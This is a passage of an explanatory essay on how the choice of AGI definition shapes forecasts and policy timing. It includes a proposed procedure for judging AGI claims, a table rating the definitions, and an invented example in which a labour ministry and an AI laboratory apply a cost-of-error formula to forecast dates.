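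Narayanan and Kapoor expect the economic effects of AI to take decades, because companies have to develop products, retrain staff and reorganise their work. They also distinguish an AI's capability from its power, since whether it can replace a medical researcher depends partly on whether we let it run large experiments on people. OpenAI's charter therefore defines AGI as a state of the world, which nobody can check by testing a system in a laboratory.

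They have some historical support. Sarma and colleagues note that productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after American factories first adopted it. They also note that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, although trying a chatbot is much easier than reorganising a hospital around one.

The argument works less well for safety, because a single dangerous model could do harm long before most businesses use anything like it. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people can choose how much power to give AI. But they admit they could be wrong about whether AI can rapidly improve itself, and they want early warning if it starts to, which requires a threshold. They have a good case for ignoring announcements of AGI, but a much weaker one against forecasting particular abilities.

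### Fixing the definition before the verdict

A proposal from June 2026 sets out a procedure for judging claims that AGI has arrived. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, J. E. Aguilera Briones argues that nobody can settle such a claim in public until people have fixed the definition and decided who certifies the result. The procedure has five main steps:

1. Decide what the definition is for. Aguilera Briones chooses public verdicts, which a law or a contract might depend on.
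2. Group the existing definitions by what they count as an achievement, such as doing tasks, replacing workers or learning new skills efficiently.
3. Rate one example from each group as low, partial or high on five criteria. Give a written reason for each rating, and don't add the ratings up.
4. Record separately who wrote the definition, who gains from the verdict, who certifies it, who can appeal and who can change the rules.
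5. Test the claim against each definition.

A definition can be judged on whether it provides a test with a clear result and whether it requires breadth that nobody can adjust after seeing how an AI did. It should also specify how far the AI must act on its own, what to compare the AI with, and how to keep results comparable over time.

| Definition | Clear test | Breadth | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability |
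|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beats people at most cognitive tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| OpenAI's charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Google DeepMind's grid of levels | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| *A Definition of AGI* | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Learning new skills efficiently (ARC-AGI) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

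Aguilera Briones applied the procedure to the claim that AI is already AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, only the first definition could support the claim, and only if people accepted the chosen tasks as broad enough. The charter's definition couldn't settle the claim without evidence about jobs, and the last three definitions didn't support it. *A Definition of AGI* also uses a well-educated adult as its standard, but it requires AI to match that adult in all ten abilities. The claim sounds convincing partly because it applies this demanding standard to tasks the claimant chose.

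One person chose the definitions, rated them and wrote the claim, and Aguilera Briones acknowledges that nobody has tested whether other people would give the same ratings. Some of the evidence is also out of date. The best entry in the 2025 ARC-AGI-2 competition scored 24%, but Sarma and colleagues report about 85% for one of Google's models by February 2026.

Forecasters may have a different purpose, so the table doesn't rank the definitions for them. Aguilera Briones notes that a forecaster can reasonably prefer a definition tied to a measurable trend, even if it would make a poor public standard. Somebody who wants to trigger protection early should tolerate some false alarms, which would be unacceptable in a definition used to settle a contract.

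### A ministry and a laboratory

An invented example, set at the start of 2027, shows how much the purpose matters. A labour ministry needs four years to set up retraining and better unemployment insurance for people who will lose their jobs. An AI laboratory needs two years to build safeguards that stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks. Both trust the same forecaster, who gives the following dates, each meaning the start of the year.

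| Threshold | 10% chance by | 20% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI in the laboratory can carry out a major cyberattack by itself | 2029 | 2030 | 2033 |
| AI has put 5% of workers out of a job | 2033 | 2035 | 2041 |

How early each should be ready depends on the cost of being wrong. Suppose that each year of being ready too early costs *E* and each year of being ready too late costs *L*. If *p* is the chance that the event has already happened, delaying readiness by a little saves *E* with probability 1 − *p* and costs *L* with probability *p*. The best date is where the two balance:

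*pL* = (1 − *p*)*E*, so *p* = *E* / (*E* + *L*)

If being ready a year late is nine times as bad for the laboratory as being ready a year early, it should be ready when the chance of the event reaches 1 in 10. For the cyberattack threshold, that is 2029, so the laboratory has to start now. If being a year late is four times as bad for the ministry as being a year early, it should be ready when the chance of mass job losses reaches 1 in 5. That is 2035, so the ministry can start in 2031.

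If the laboratory followed the job-loss threshold instead, it would aim to be ready in 2033. By then there is a 50% chance that the dangerous AI already exists, five times the risk the laboratory meant to accept.

If the ministry followed the cyberattack threshold, it would aim to be ready by 2030, which would have required starting a year ago. If it started now, it would be ready in 2031, four years earlier than necessary. If the programme costs $300 million a year to run, those four years would waste $1.2 billion. The ministry would also have to design its retraining courses before it knew which jobs AI was likely to replace.

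If the ministry waited for the job losses, it would be four years late. Sarma and colleagues similarly argue that real governments can wait for economic effects before paying out more support, but need years to pass the laws and build the programmes to deliver it.

### What the disagreement is about

The choice of definition would matter much less if AI gained all its abilities at about the same time, because any reasonable threshold would then give nearly the same date. Ngo expects AI to master tasks of similar length at fairly similar times. Cotra expects robots to learn many physical tasks at once, much as language models learned programming, conversation and essay writing at around the same time.

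So far, the abilities have arrived separately, since AI can prove famous theorems but can't yet drive everywhere a person can. The 69-year gap between researchers' dates for HLMI and full automation is weaker evidence, because much of it may come from how the questions were asked. If AI automated AI research, the remaining abilities might follow quickly. Until that happens, forecasting each ability separately is safer, and it does little harm if the dates turn out to be close.

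People also disagree about whether AI needs physical skill to have very large effects. Lee's 50-year median depends largely on robots, since he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary mental abilities within ten years. But the need for physical skill varies with the effect. A self-sufficient AI population would need robots or some other way to act on the physical world, while AI could carry out a cyberattack or cause large job losses without either, because Americans whose jobs can be done entirely from home earn nearly half of all wages. A government that waited for an AI that could drive a truck might therefore prepare too late for the effects that concerned it most.

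The remaining disagreement is about how much relevance to give up for precision, and more evidence about AI won't settle it. Somebody building a track record needs questions with clear answers, while somebody planning a career may prefer a forecast of the event that matters to them, even if its date is vague. A forecaster can serve both by giving a date for a milestone that others can check and estimating how long after it the important consequence will follow. For example, they might predict that AI will be able to do 99% of remote jobs by 2035 and that mass unemployment will follow five years later. The five-year gap may well be the least certain part of the forecast, and readers wouldn't see it if the forecaster published only the first date.
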